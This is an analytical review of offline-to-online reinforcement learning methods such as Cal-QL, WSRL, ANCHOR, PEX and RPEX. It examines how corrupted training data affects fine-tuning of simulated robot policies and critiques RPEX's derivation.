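Most research on offline-to-online reinforcement learning uses accurate datasets. These experiments show which parts of pretraining survive fine-tuning and when they are worth keeping. None includes false records, so applying the results to corrupted data is an inference.

### The early collapse

A pretrained policy often gets much worse as soon as fine-tuning begins. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) call this catastrophic failure and measure it as the drop from the starting success rate to the lowest rate in the first 100,000 online steps. On one of the Kitchen tasks, CQL fine-tuned without its pretraining data started at about 70% and fell to zero. After 400,000 steps it had recovered only to 44%.

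Researchers have proposed several causes, which can act together. One is miscalibrated values. Suppose the walking robot's usual torque in some posture has a true value of 100, but a pessimistic critic estimates it at 60. During fine-tuning the robot tries another torque, whose true value is 75, and the new data soon correct the critic's estimate for that torque to 75. The policy then moves towards the worse torque because the critic still estimates the better one at 60.

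Distribution shift may also explain why success drops early in fine-tuning. Once the policy changes, the robot reaches postures that the log doesn't cover, where the critic can only extrapolate. In a separate test on a Kitchen task, Cho and colleagues measured the share of states visited early in fine-tuning that were more unusual than 95% of the logged states. With their own method, the share was 44% and success dropped by 3 percentage points. With a fading imitation penalty, the share was 77% and success dropped by 58 points. On a door-opening task, however, the share was about 95% with every method, and the policies rarely succeeded even before fine-tuning, so success could not drop much. Cho and colleagues treat the link between unusual states and lost success as an association, not a proven cause.

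A third possible cause is the loss of the old data. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned without the old data and tracked the critic's error on it. In an example where the pretrained policy was worse than the data, this error exceeded 1,000 during the first 100,000 steps, and the critic's values for the old data diverged. Where the policy was better than the data, the error peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge.

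This measurement would be harder to interpret if the log were corrupted. Error on the old data could rise because the critic had forgotten accurate values, or because it had corrected false ones and so no longer fit the corrupted records.

### What Cal-QL, RLPD and WSRL keep

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which Nakamoto and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses miscalibration. CQL, its parent method, adds this penalty to the critic's loss:

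$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The penalty, with strength α, lowers the estimated values of actions the policy proposes and raises those of recorded actions. Cal-QL replaces the first Q with max(Q, V^μ), where V^μ is a reference value that the designer can estimate from the logged returns. The penalty then stops pushing an estimate down once it is below the reference. If the reference in the example is 85, the penalty no longer drives the good torque's value down to 60, so the torque worth 75 is less likely to be rated above it.

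False rewards could undo this calibration. If an attacker reverses the sign of 30% of the rewards, the reference value drops from 85 to 34 on average, which is too low to stop the critic's estimate from falling to 60.

RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), by Ball and colleagues, keeps only the dataset. It starts from random weights and draws half of every batch from the old dataset and half from new experience. Warm-start RL (WSRL), which recalibrates the critic with a short warm-up, keeps the pretrained policy and critic but drops the dataset. The frozen pretrained policy first collects new data, 5,000 steps in the experiments of Cho and colleagues, and WSRL then trains both policy and critic with ordinary SAC. A related method, PORL (policy-only reinforcement learning fine-tuning), discards the critic as well as the dataset and trains a new critic on data that the pretrained policy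 collects.

| Method | Pretrained policy | Pretrained critic | Old data | Pessimism online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | Kept | Kept | Half of each batch | Calibrated penalty |
| RLPD | Not used | Not used | Half of each batch | None |
| WSRL | Kept | Kept | Discarded | None |
| PORL | Kept | Discarded | Discarded | None |

Errors in a corrupted log can affect each method differently. RLPD cannot inherit damaged weights, but it trains on the false records throughout. WSRL does not train on those records during fine-tuning, but it starts with a policy and critic trained on them. PORL inherits errors only through the policy, which still determines the first data that the new critic is trained on.

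### False records in each batch

In a batch of 256 transitions, RLPD and Cal-QL replay 128 from the old dataset. If 30% of that dataset is corrupted, about 38 transitions in the batch are corrupted even when all the new data is clean. If half of the new data is also corrupted, that adds 64, for a total of about 102.

| Old data in the batch | New data | Corrupted transitions in a batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
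| None | Clean | 0 |
| Half, 30% corrupted | Clean | About 38 (15%) |
| None | Half corrupted | 128 (50%) |
| Half, 30% corrupted | Half corrupted | About 102 (40%) |

As the last two rows show, old data can lower the overall corruption rate when the new data are worse.

The designer could instead sample uniformly from a single buffer containing both the log and the new data. If the log has 100,000 transitions and the new data is clean, the first batches hold about 77 corrupted transitions, falling to 38 after 100,000 online steps and 15 after 400,000. A single buffer therefore gives the critic more corrupted transitions than half-and-half batches do early on, when collapse is most likely, and fewer later.

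Fixed shares also repeat old transitions more often. With one update per step for 400,000 steps, half-and-half sampling draws each of the 100,000 old transitions about 512 times and each new one an average of 128 times. These counts measure only exposure; harm also depends on the type of error and the loss function.

### Replay and pessimism tested separately

To test whether old data stabilise training, Cho and colleagues switched replay and the pessimism penalty on and off in CQL. With the penalty on, removing replay often caused a sharp early drop in performance. Without replay, removing the penalty gave the same or better final performance on all four tasks.

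A further experiment complicates the case for replay. It covered two Kitchen tasks and two Adroit tasks, opening a door and turning a pen, with five random seeds each:

| Condition | Average early drop (percentage points) | Average final success |
|---|---|---|
| Replay and penalty | 40 | 75% |
| Replay, no penalty | 50 | 85% |
| Neither | 51 | 67% |

Replay without the penalty did almost nothing to prevent the collapse, although it improved the final result. Combining the two helped mainly on the pen task, where adding the penalty to replay cut the drop from 65 points to 28. On the door task, adding the penalty increased the drop from 15 points to 28.

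The early collapse is therefore a weaker reason to keep a corrupted log than it first appears. The 18-point gain in final success is a stronger reason, but Cho and colleagues measured it with accurate records, and false records could reduce or reverse it.

### Remedies that did not prevent the collapse

Cho and colleagues next tried existing ways to stabilise training without old data. They varied the update-to-data (UTD) ratio (the number of training updates per unit of new experience), the lengths of pretraining and warm-up, the batch size, the learning rates, the width of the networks and the normalisation of their layers. None of these changes prevented the collapse consistently across tasks. Adjusting Cal-QL's penalty reduced the collapse on two AntMaze tasks, but not reliably elsewhere.

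The next experiment tested whether success rates collapse because the critic changes too quickly. It added a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new critics' action preferences. A stronger penalty slowed the critic's change, but success rates still collapsed.

Warning signs computed from the critic were no more useful. One was the share of states in which the current critic preferred the new policy's action but the critic at the end of training preferred the old policy's. The other measured how abruptly the critic's values changed between updates. Neither rose consistently before a collapse, although Cho and colleagues ran these tests with only three seeds. They conclude that the critic-side remedies they tried are not enough, but they do not rule out the critic as a cause.

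If that conclusion also holds for corrupted data, repairing the critic alone may not make the transition safe. But a critic trained on false next states can have much larger errors than one trained on clean data, so correcting it might matter more when the data is corrupted.

### An anchor that fades

ANCHOR, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, constrains the policy instead. It trains the policy to maximise

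$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_t(s,a)]-\beta_t\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{off}}(\cdot|s)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and the states come from online experience. SAC's usual bonus for random actions is left out of the formula. The weight of the anchor falls in a straight line to zero:

$$\beta_t=\beta_0\max\left(1-\frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{KL}}},\,0\right)$$

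Cho and colleagues set $T_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between 40,000 and 160,000 steps, depending on the task. ANCHOR can also keep a small part of CQL's penalty on the critic. They kept the penalty at a fifth of its offline strength on the two Kitchen tasks and removed it on the other four.

In a single state, the ideal solution multiplies the old policy's probability for each action by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the pretrained policy chooses a steady torque 90% of the time and a risky one 10%, and the critic's Q-value is 1 point higher for the risky torque. At β = 1, the new policy chooses the steady torque 77% of the time. This falls to 55% at β = 0.5 and 6% at β = 0.2. Lowering β gradually therefore allows time for training to correct the critic's errors before they fully affect the policy.

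The calculation is the same whichever torque is really better. If training on corrupted actions had made the policy favour the worse torque, and the online critic correctly assigned the better one a higher value, the anchor would delay the correction.

### Results on six tasks

Cho and colleagues compared ANCHOR with other methods on two AntMaze, two Kitchen and two Adroit tasks, with five seeds each. No method had access to the old data, so Cal-QL ran without the replay it normally uses. These are averages over the six tasks:

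| Method | Starting success | Early drop (percentage points) | Success after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 | 95.7% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 | 84.2% |
| PORL | 48.8% | 47.3 | 79.2% |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 34.5 | 69.2% |
| CQL | 41.3% | 38.5 | 61.7% |
| IQL | 27.8% | 23.7 | 18.5% |

Results on some tasks differed from the averages. On one AntMaze task, WSRL's early drop was slightly smaller than ANCHOR's. PORL finished higher than ANCHOR on one Kitchen task, at 88% against 81%. On the door task, every method fell to zero at some point. Cho and colleagues chose ANCHOR's settings separately for each task from 18 combinations, but largely used published settings for the other methods.

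Performance can recover after a collapse. On the Kitchen task where CQL never recovered, WSRL's performance fell from 73% to about 5% and then rose to 93%. A drop like this does no damage in a simulator, but it might damage a physical robot.

IQL, the basis of most corruption-robust methods, finished lowest. On the pen task it started at 89%, lost 83 points early on and ended at 33%. Adding a fading anchor to IQL reduced the initial drop on both tasks where Cho and colleagues tried it, but did not improve the final result. They suspect that IQL's own offline bias limits how much it can improve.

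An experiment tested whether the anchor needs to fade by comparing ANCHOR with a version that kept the anchor at full strength and one without an anchor. The permanent anchor limited the early drop in performance but could hold back later improvement, especially when the pretrained policy was weak. Without an anchor, performance collapsed on all three tasks tested.

### What anchoring to a damaged policy costs

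Cho and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which here means the gap between the optimal return and the current policy's return, summed over steps. The anchor is active for the first $T_1$ steps and absent for the remaining $T_2$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le T_1\,\Delta_{\text{off}}+\frac{A_{\max}C_{\text{occ}}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\frac{\delta_t}{2}}+\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{base}}(T_2)$$

$\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is the pretrained policy's shortfall from the optimum. The middle term accounts for how far the policy moves while anchored. In it, δ is the KL divergence permitted at each step, $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, and $C_{\text{occ}}$ measures how strongly a change in the policy alters which states it visits. The last term is the regret after the anchor is removed.

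If the anchor is so tight that the policy cannot move, δ is zero and the regret in the first phase is exactly $T_1\Delta_{\text{off}}$. For example, if returns are success rates and the optimum is 100%, holding a policy at 70% success for 80,000 steps gives a regret of 80,000 × 0.3 = 24,000. If corruption has reduced the same policy to 20% success, the regret is 80,000 × 0.8 = 64,000.

Whether the anchor is worth using depends on how the policy would perform without it. If either policy would otherwise fall to zero for the whole phase, losing 80,000, the anchor prevents 56,000 of that loss for the good policy but only 16,000 for the damaged one. If the damaged policy would instead fall to zero for half the phase and then reach 50%, the anchor makes things worse, because the policy loses 64,000 with it and 60,000 without it.

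The experiments fit this reasoning, although the policies were weak for reasons other than corruption. When Cho and colleagues started from checkpoints with low success rates, the anchor affected the early drop less than with stronger checkpoints. On two other tasks, where pretraining had achieved almost nothing, they set the anchor's weight to zero.

A second theorem shows that if the policy stays within a KL divergence of δ from the pretrained one, the critic's average error on the states and actions the policy visits can change by at most an amount proportional to √δ. The anchor therefore helps keep the critic's error low if the critic was accurate for the pretrained policy. If false records have already made the critic wrong there, the anchor keeps the policy where the critic is wrong. Cho and colleagues state that the critic's accuracy is a separate premise, and describe their theorems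 as an interpretation of anchoring, not a guarantee that training converges.

### Keeping the policy or the dataset

Li, Ni and colleagues propose comparing the pretrained policy's average return with that of the trajectories in the dataset, and preserving whichever is better. The regime is "superior" when the policy is better, "inferior" when the dataset is better, and "comparable" when they are about equal.

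The rule comes from splitting the policy's best fine-tuning score into three parts. Suppose the policy scores 60 before fine-tuning and the dataset averages 40. If the policy falls to 10 during fine-tuning and then reaches 90, its best score equals the better starting point (60), minus the loss below it (50), plus the rise from the lowest point (80). This sum is true by definition, but the rule adds a testable claim that keeping the stronger source limits the loss without preventing the rise.

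Li, Ni and colleagues tested the claim on 21 D4RL datasets with three pretraining methods, for 63 settings with ten seeds each. In every setting they compared the better of two policy-preserving methods with the better of two replay methods. The policy-preserving methods used either a warm-up or continued pessimism. Both replay methods drew half of each batch from the old data, but one kept the pretrained weights and the other reset them.

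| Regime | Preserving the policy was better | No clear difference | Keeping the dataset was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior (32 settings) | **24** | 6 | 2 |
| Comparable (8) | 2 | **2** | 4 |
| Inferior (23) | 1 | 3 | **19** |

The predictions were right in 45 of 63 settings (71%), and the opposite of the prediction happened in three. Always predicting that preserving the policy would be better would have been right in 27 settings. The rule failed in most comparable settings, although the average difference there was below 0.1 in six of eight.

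These details also affect what a designer should discard. In the superior regime, a warm-up beat continued pessimism in 27 of 32 settings. In the inferior regime, resetting the weights beat keeping them in 13 of 23 settings, so a poor pretrained network can be worse than starting from scratch.

The rule could mislead a designer whose log is corrupted. Suppose the trajectories in a clean log return 2,000 on average and the policy trained on it returns 2,800. A designer following the rule would correctly favour the policy. If 30% of the recorded states were corrupted but the rewards were unchanged, the log's average return would still be 2,000, but the policy trained on it might return only 1,000. The designer would then replay the dataset, including the false records that damaged the policy.

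False rewards cause a different problem, because they make the log's average return unreliable. Reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards would lower that average from 2,000 to 800, although the logged behaviour would be as good as before. The designer can measure the policy's return by running it, but can only calculate the log's return from the recorded rewards. In the experiments, the dataset's average return was reliable because every reward was true.

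Li, Ni and colleagues also tried classifying settings by the critic's values instead of by returns. Accuracy fell to 51%, and in 30% of settings the result was the opposite of the prediction. Even with clean data, the critic's values are therefore an unreliable basis for deciding what to keep.

### When fine-tuning makes a good policy worse

The methods above start from benchmark datasets, whereas Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, had each agent collect its own data. They trained SAC from scratch, paused to train an offline policy on the collected data, and then fine-tuned that policy, within a total of 1.5 million steps. They used 12 environments and rescaled scores so that SAC trained for all 1.5 million steps scored 100.

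Fine-tuning with IQL lowered the score in most environments. When the dataset was SAC's whole training history, the score fell from 108.4 to 102.5 on Hopper, from 128.1 to 101.0 on the pen task and from 180.3 to 98.6 on the hammer task. PEX lowered the score in every environment except Kitchen. Cal-QL improved its starting policy more often, but that policy was usually so poor that Cal-QL never produced the best final result.

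The comparison disadvantaged fine-tuning in two ways. Su and colleagues fine-tuned for only 400,000 to 450,000 steps, whereas earlier studies of these methods used a million. When they extended IQL's fine-tuning on Hopper to a million steps, performance dropped sharply, recovered and eventually exceeded its starting level. They also chose the best of several offline checkpoints by testing them in the environment, but used the last fine-tuned policy without such a selection.

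Su and colleagues' analysis of Cal-QL also shows that average return is a limited measure of a dataset's usefulness. SAC's history on Hopper had an average return of 49.6, close to the 50.6 of the corresponding D4RL medium dataset, but Cal-QL's offline policy scored 54.2 with SAC's history and 103.0 with the medium dataset. In SAC's history, a few episodes had very high returns and most had low ones, and Su and colleagues suggest that pessimistic methods cannot make use of rare good episodes. Corruption in those few episodes could further reduce the useful part of such a log.

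In a Kitchen environment, one study changed only the reward for Cal-QL and still scored the policies by the original reward. The original reward was 1 at each step that completed a subtask, and the new one was the number of subtasks completed so far. In two experiments, the final scores rose from 41.2 to 50.0 and from 25.3 to 56.9, even though fine-tuning started from lower-scoring offline policies. Fine-tuning can therefore be sensitive to the form of the rewards even when, as here, they are all accurate.

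### Deciding during fine-tuning

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, argue that no fixed choice will work everywhere. On D4RL tasks, they switched the pretrained weights, the pessimism penalty and the old data on or off one at a time. Every choice helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The effect of the penalty depended on whether the old data stayed in the batches, so a designer cannot make the choices separately. The paper does not independently confirm the three regimes, because Lu Li and Pierre-Luc Bacon worked on both studies.

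Ma and colleagues recommend that designers check how well the pretrained components suit the task before fine-tuning, and keep checking as new data arrive, but they do not offer a complete set of tests. Such checks are more useful when the log is corrupted, because new experience may be the only evidence to check the old records against. They are also harder if the new records pass through the same faulty sensors or software.

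Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, automate one such decision, which policy to fine-tune. They pretrained 16 candidates for each dataset using four algorithms, two batch sizes and two learning rates. They then had a million online transitions to divide among the candidates, in rounds that each used 4,000 transitions to fine-tune one candidate and 1,000 to test it.

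After each round, their method fits a straight line to the candidate's recent scores, forecasts its future score and calculates the uncertainty of the forecast. It next chooses the candidate with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\text{best score so far}-\text{forecast}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Suppose the best score so far is 80. A candidate with a forecast of 74 and an uncertainty of 3 falls short of 80 by 2.0 times its uncertainty, while one with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 15 falls short by about 1.3 times its uncertainty. The method chooses the second because it has a better chance of exceeding 80.

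Bozkurt and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy they could, with perfect foresight, have reached from any candidate. Active selection averaged 82.3. Fine-tuning one randomly chosen candidate averaged 64.3, and dividing the budget equally averaged 63.1. Without fine-tuning, the best candidate averaged 28.6.

The method could suit a corrupted log because it evaluates candidates by their performance in the environment, not by recorded returns. The pool could include policies from several corruption-robust methods, or from one method with different settings. This would make it easier to tune RIQL on a log of unknown quality, but it would require many online trials with correct rewards.

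However, Bozkurt and colleagues' results provide little evidence about preserving a good policy. On Hopper, even the best pretrained candidates scored below 3, so almost all of the final performance came from online learning. Active selection also had trouble on Swimmer and Ant, where many candidates showed no early progress and the method could use up its budget switching among them. Candidates trained on badly corrupted data might also show no early progress, and a short trial could not distinguish those that need more time from those that will never recover.

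## Experiments with corruption in both phases

He et al. (NeurIPS 2025) corrupted both the offline log and the new experience. They altered 30% of the transitions in the medium-replay logs for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, at a scale of 1, then trained IQL and RIQL on these logs for two million updates. They then fine-tuned for a million online steps, altering each new transition with 50% probability at the same scale. In each run, they corrupted the same single field in both phases.

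The error enters only when the algorithm stores the transition, so the robot still acts on its true posture. Each score is the average of the last three evaluations over five random seeds, and each evaluation runs ten episodes in a clean simulator.

### Policy expansion

The method that He and colleagues built on comes from research on clean data. Zhang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop early online training from destroying useful pretrained behaviour. Their method, policy expansion (PEX), freezes the pretrained policy and adds a second policy that learns online. In each state both policies propose an action, and PEX picks proposal *i* with probability

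$$P_i=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha)}$$

The temperature α controls how strongly PEX favours the action with the higher value, and 1/α is 3 for locomotion. If the critic assigns a value of 1.0 to the frozen policy's action and 0.5 to the new policy's action, PEX picks the frozen policy's action 82% of the time. The odds depend only on the difference between the two values. During testing, PEX always picks the action with the higher value, so the frozen policy can still control the robot after fine-tuning.

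Zhang, Xu and Yu tested PEX on 15 clean D4RL tasks, where it performed better overall than the other methods they tried. Performance dropped clearly when they discarded the pretrained policy, let it keep training, or discarded the pretrained critic. Discarding the old dataset did less harm.

When the log is corrupted, the critic that ranks the two proposals has been trained on false records. If it overrates a bad torque proposed by the frozen policy, PEX will keep choosing that torque until new data correct the estimate.

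### Scores after fine-tuning

He and colleagues compared PEX with direct fine-tuning, which simply continues training the pretrained policy and critic, and with their own method, robust policy expansion (RPEX). RPEX adds a term to PEX's selection rule. These are the average scores over the three tasks for policies pretrained with RIQL:

| Corrupted field | Before fine-tuning | Direct fine-tuning | PEX | RPEX |
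|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| All twelve settings | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Direct fine-tuning lowered the score in four of the twelve settings. The largest losses were on Hopper with corrupted states, from 78.3 to 29.2, and on Walker2d with corrupted actions, from 85.9 to 48.8. RPEX lowered the score in two settings, both with corrupted states, but by much less. The score fell from 78.3 to 73.1 on Hopper and from 32.2 to 30.5 on Walker2d.

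Policies pretrained with IQL started lower, at 44.5, and finished at 50.3 with direct fine-tuning, 53.5 with PEX and 59.1 with RPEX. Direct fine-tuning cut RIQL's lead over IQL from 13.9 points to 4.6. It reversed the ranking on Walker2d with corrupted actions, where IQL rose from 64.7 to 106.8 and RIQL fell to 48.8, so the more robust offline method was not always the better starting point.

Some caution is warranted in interpreting differences in a single setting. Before fine-tuning, IQL scored 75.8 on Hopper with corrupted states, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 52.0 at the same corruption rate and scale. The averages over all twelve settings are much closer, at 44.5 and 43.6.

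### The claim that corruption makes policies heavy-tailed

Yang and colleagues traced IQL's failures to heavy-tailed targets for the critic. A later paper by He and colleagues argues that corruption also makes the policy heavy-tailed, so that it gives too much probability to extreme actions. This matters once the robot samples its actions during fine-tuning instead of always taking the most likely one. If 1% of the sampled torques are bad enough to cause a stumble, the robot has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one.

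They measured the effect on Hopper with 5,000 samples from each trained policy. The excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, was about 0.3 for IQL trained on clean data and higher for the policies trained on corrupted data. RIQL's policies had heavier tails than IQL's, so RIQL seems to reduce the tail in the critic's targets but make the policy's tail heavier. Yang and colleagues used the version of kurtosis that is 3 for a normal distribution, so 0.3 here corresponds to 3.3 on their scale.

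A small maze experiment shows the proposed mechanism most clearly. The agent could move in eight directions, and its reward was the negative of its distance from the goal. He and colleagues added noise to half of the states in the dataset and reported these results:

| Policy | Training data | Excess kurtosis | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Clean | −0.24 | 18.4 |
| IQL | Corrupted | 30.05 | 27.6 |
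| IQL with RPEX's term | Corrupted | −0.14 | 20.4 |

The evidence from the simulated robots is weaker. On HalfCheetah with corrupted rewards, RIQL's actions had an excess kurtosis of 7.99, which RPEX's term reduced to 4.42. But IQL trained on clean data had a value of 3.65, so a policy can have a heavy tail by this measure without corruption. The comparison lacks a RIQL policy trained on clean data, so some of the difference between 7.99 and 3.65 may come from RIQL itself.

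It is also unclear what the kurtosis of these policies measures. Zhang, Xu and Yu used a Gaussian policy with the same spread in every state, and a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. He and colleagues built on the same code. If they kept this type of policy, its actions could not be heavy-tailed in any single posture. A high kurtosis would have to come from pooling actions across postures, and would mean that the policy's usual torque is extreme in a few postures. Some of those extreme torques could be correct, such as those needed to recover from a rare stumble.

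PEX also takes the frozen policy's most likely action instead of sampling one. If RPEX does the same, the frozen policy never contributes actions from the tail of its distribution to exploration.

The losses do not fit the heavy-tail explanation well either. He and colleagues found the heaviest policy tails when rewards were corrupted. But on Hopper, where they took those measurements, RIQL lost 4.6 points under direct fine-tuning with corrupted rewards and 49.1 with corrupted states. Heavy tails may slow exploration, but much of the damage must have another cause.

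### RPEX's extra term

RPEX borrows inverse probability weighting from survey statistics, where dividing by the probability of an observation makes rare observations count for more. For each proposed action it computes

$$w_i=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)-V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i|s)},\,-10{,}000,\,100\right)$$

and then uses the selection rule

$$P_i=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)+\kappa w_i}{\sum_j\left[\exp(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha)+\kappa w_j\right]}$$

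Here κ is a constant, set to 0.1 in the main experiment, and $\pi_i(a_i|s)$ is the probability density of the action under the policy that proposed it. An action with a lower value than the state's gets a negative *w*, and the penalty is largest when the policy rarely proposes that action. The upper limit of 100 caps the bonus for rare actions that look good.

Suppose V is 1.0 in some posture. The frozen policy proposes an unusual torque with a value of 0.8, and the new policy proposes an ordinary one with a value of 1.1.

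| | Frozen policy's torque | New policy's torque |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Density | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| exp(3Q) | 11.0 | 27.1 |
| Probability under PEX | 29% | 71% |
| *w* | −100 | 0.2 |
| exp(3Q) + 0.1*w* | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Probability under RPEX | 4% | 96% |

If the frozen policy's torque also had a density of 0.5, the penalty would be negligible and RPEX would still pick that torque 29% of the time.

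Both Q and V come from the critic, which trained on corrupted data. If the unusual torque were a good recovery move that the critic undervalued, RPEX would still penalise it and delay the correction. He et al. acknowledge that RPEX can penalise promising actions, but they argue that most of the actions it penalises are poor.

### An error in the derivation

He and colleagues present the rule as the solution to an optimisation problem. The objective adds up the expected value of the chosen action, a bonus for randomness and the inverse-probability term. Their proof correctly arrives at

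$$P_i\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a_i)}{\alpha}+\kappa\,\frac{Q(s,a_i)-V(s)}{\pi_i(a_i|s)}\right)$$

In the next line, however, the second term has moved outside the exponential. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the two rules differ. In the example, the derived rule would pick the unusual torque about 0.002% of the time, compared with 4% under the published rule.

Unlike the derived rule, the published rule can also produce negative probabilities. If the density of the unusual torque were 0.001 instead of 0.002, its weight would be 11.0 − 20 = −9.0. The formula would then give probabilities of −49% and 149%, and it does not handle this case.

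Unlike the derived rule, the published rule also depends on the overall level of the values. Adding 3 to V and to both Q-values does not change which torque is better, or the odds under the derived rule. Under the published rule, the exponentials grow to about 89,000 and 220,000, so the penalty of 10 becomes negligible and the probability of the unusual torque returns to 29%.

With κ = 0.1, the largest possible penalty is 1,000, and exp(3Q) exceeds that once Q is above about 2.3. The extra term's effect therefore depends on how the designer scales the rewards. The proof doesn't support the published rule, so the case for RPEX depends on the experiments.

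### How much the extra term contributes

He and colleagues report that RPEX improves on PEX by about 13.6%. That figure matches the average gain across both pretraining methods when each gain is divided by the score before fine-tuning. With IQL, RPEX beat PEX by 5.6 points, which is 12.6% of the initial score of 44.5. With RIQL, it beat PEX by 8.6 points, which is 14.7% of the initial 58.4. Relative to PEX's final scores, the gains are about 10% with IQL and 12.8% with RIQL.

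Not all of this gain comes from the extra term. When the states are corrupted, RPEX also trains the policy with a different rule, AlignIQL, which an earlier paper by He and colleagues introduced. AlignIQL weights each recorded action by

$$\exp\left(-\eta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\right)$$

At the setting used, η = 3, AlignIQL gives advantages of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 weights of about 0.47, 1 and 0.47, whereas IQL usually gives them 4.5, 1 and 0.2. AlignIQL therefore gives the most weight to actions whose value matches V, and little to any that look exceptionally good or bad. That could help with false states, because pairing an action with the wrong posture can make it look much better or worse than it was.

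In a separate test, AlignIQL clearly improved RPEX with corrupted states, while the usual weights worked better with the other kinds of corruption. The PEX runs kept RIQL's own policy update, so the comparison between PEX and RPEX reflects two changes at once in the three settings with corrupted states. These settings account for about a third of RPEX's total gain. Over the other nine settings, RPEX averaged 86.2 and PEX 78.5.

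The tuning, however, favoured PEX, because He and colleagues tried several temperatures and numbers of updates for it in each setting and reported the best result. They kept RPEX's κ and temperature fixed throughout the main experiment. On Hopper, RPEX's extra term added 2.6% to PEX's training time with IQL and 13.6% with RIQL.

The limits on *w* help to show which part of the term matters. He and colleagues varied them on Walker2d and obtained these scores, with standard deviations:

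| Limits on *w* | Next states corrupted | Actions corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 to 100 (default) | 92.2 ± 1.4 | 118.9 ± 10.1 |
| −100 to 100 | 90.8 ± 30.0 | 108.4 ± 1.1 |
| 0 to 100 | 62.1 ± 38.6 | 62.7 ± 44.2 |
| −10,000 to 10,000 | 96.7 ± 1.7 | 105.5 ± 0.1 |

With a lower limit of 0, RPEX cannot penalise poor actions and only gives a bonus to good ones, especially rare ones. Its scores fell well below PEX's 89.5 and 109.2, so the benefit evidently comes from the penalty. With corrupted next states, a weaker penalty gave almost the same average, but the results varied far more between seeds.

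### Training choices under corruption

Yang and colleagues found that deterministic policies generally did better than stochastic ones in offline training. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on Hopper with corrupted actions or next states, deterministic policies did worse, which they attribute to poor exploration, since a deterministic policy explores only through small amounts of noise added to its actions. Normalising the states helped, as it had offline, and changing κ had little effect on the results.

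On clean data, a higher update-to-data (UTD) ratio generally speeds up learning. On corrupted data, a higher ratio helped mainly when the actions were corrupted, and it slightly lowered performance overall. He and colleagues suggest that the policy update resembles ordinary supervised learning, which tolerates noisy labels well and benefits from more training.

They also tried four updates per step for the critic alone on Walker2d. With corrupted next states, the average score barely changed, from 92.2 to 92.6, but the standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 10.0. With corrupted actions, the score fell from 118.9 to 96.7. The second comparison is hard to interpret because the paper labels 118.9 as a result with one update per step, but its list of settings gives four for corrupted actions.

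Removing the old log from the training batches made almost no difference to RPEX, which He and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But at their corruption rates, removing the log raises the share of false records in each batch from 40% to 50%. It also removes accurate records, a change that lowered final success in the clean-data experiments of Cho and colleagues. However, training the new policy without stale data might raise the score. The RPEX result does not show whether to keep a corrupted log when the new data is clean, because removing the log would then lower the share of false records.

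### Adversarial attacks, mixed attacks and mazes

Two further tests, run on Hopper with three seeds, started from policies trained on randomly corrupted next states. In the mixed attack, He and colleagues corrupted both rewards and next states online. In the adversarial attack, they used a separate trained agent to search for next states with low values, as Yang and colleagues had done offline. RPEX outperformed PEX and direct fine-tuning in both tests.

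The adversarial search took only two gradient steps per record, compared with 100 in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so it may not have found the most harmful alterations. The offline corruption was random, so neither test covers an attacker who chooses the alterations in both phases.

The maze experiments used the large AntMaze tasks with milder corruption, applied to 20% of the offline transitions at a scale of 0.3 and 30% of the online transitions at a scale of 0.5. Over ten seeds, the average score was 26.6 before fine-tuning, 26.1 after fine-tuning with PEX, and 34.1 after fine-tuning with RPEX.

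| Task and corrupted field | Before fine-tuning | PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-play, next state | 33.3 | 37.8 | 38.9 |
| Large-play, state | 23.3 | 21.1 | 35.3 |
| Large-diverse, next state | 23.3 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Large-diverse, state | 26.7 | 25.6 | 36.7 |

Almost four fifths of RPEX's advantage comes from the two rows with corrupted states. He et al. kept the main experiment's settings, so these are again the cases where RPEX also uses AlignIQL.

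### Why corrupted states are the hardest case

Even RPEX did not improve on the pretrained policy for Hopper and Walker2d when the states were corrupted. He and colleagues attribute this to false observations, which lead the robot to select poor or unfamiliar actions. That explanation conflicts with their algorithm, in which the policy selects an action from the true state and the corruption happens afterwards, in storage.

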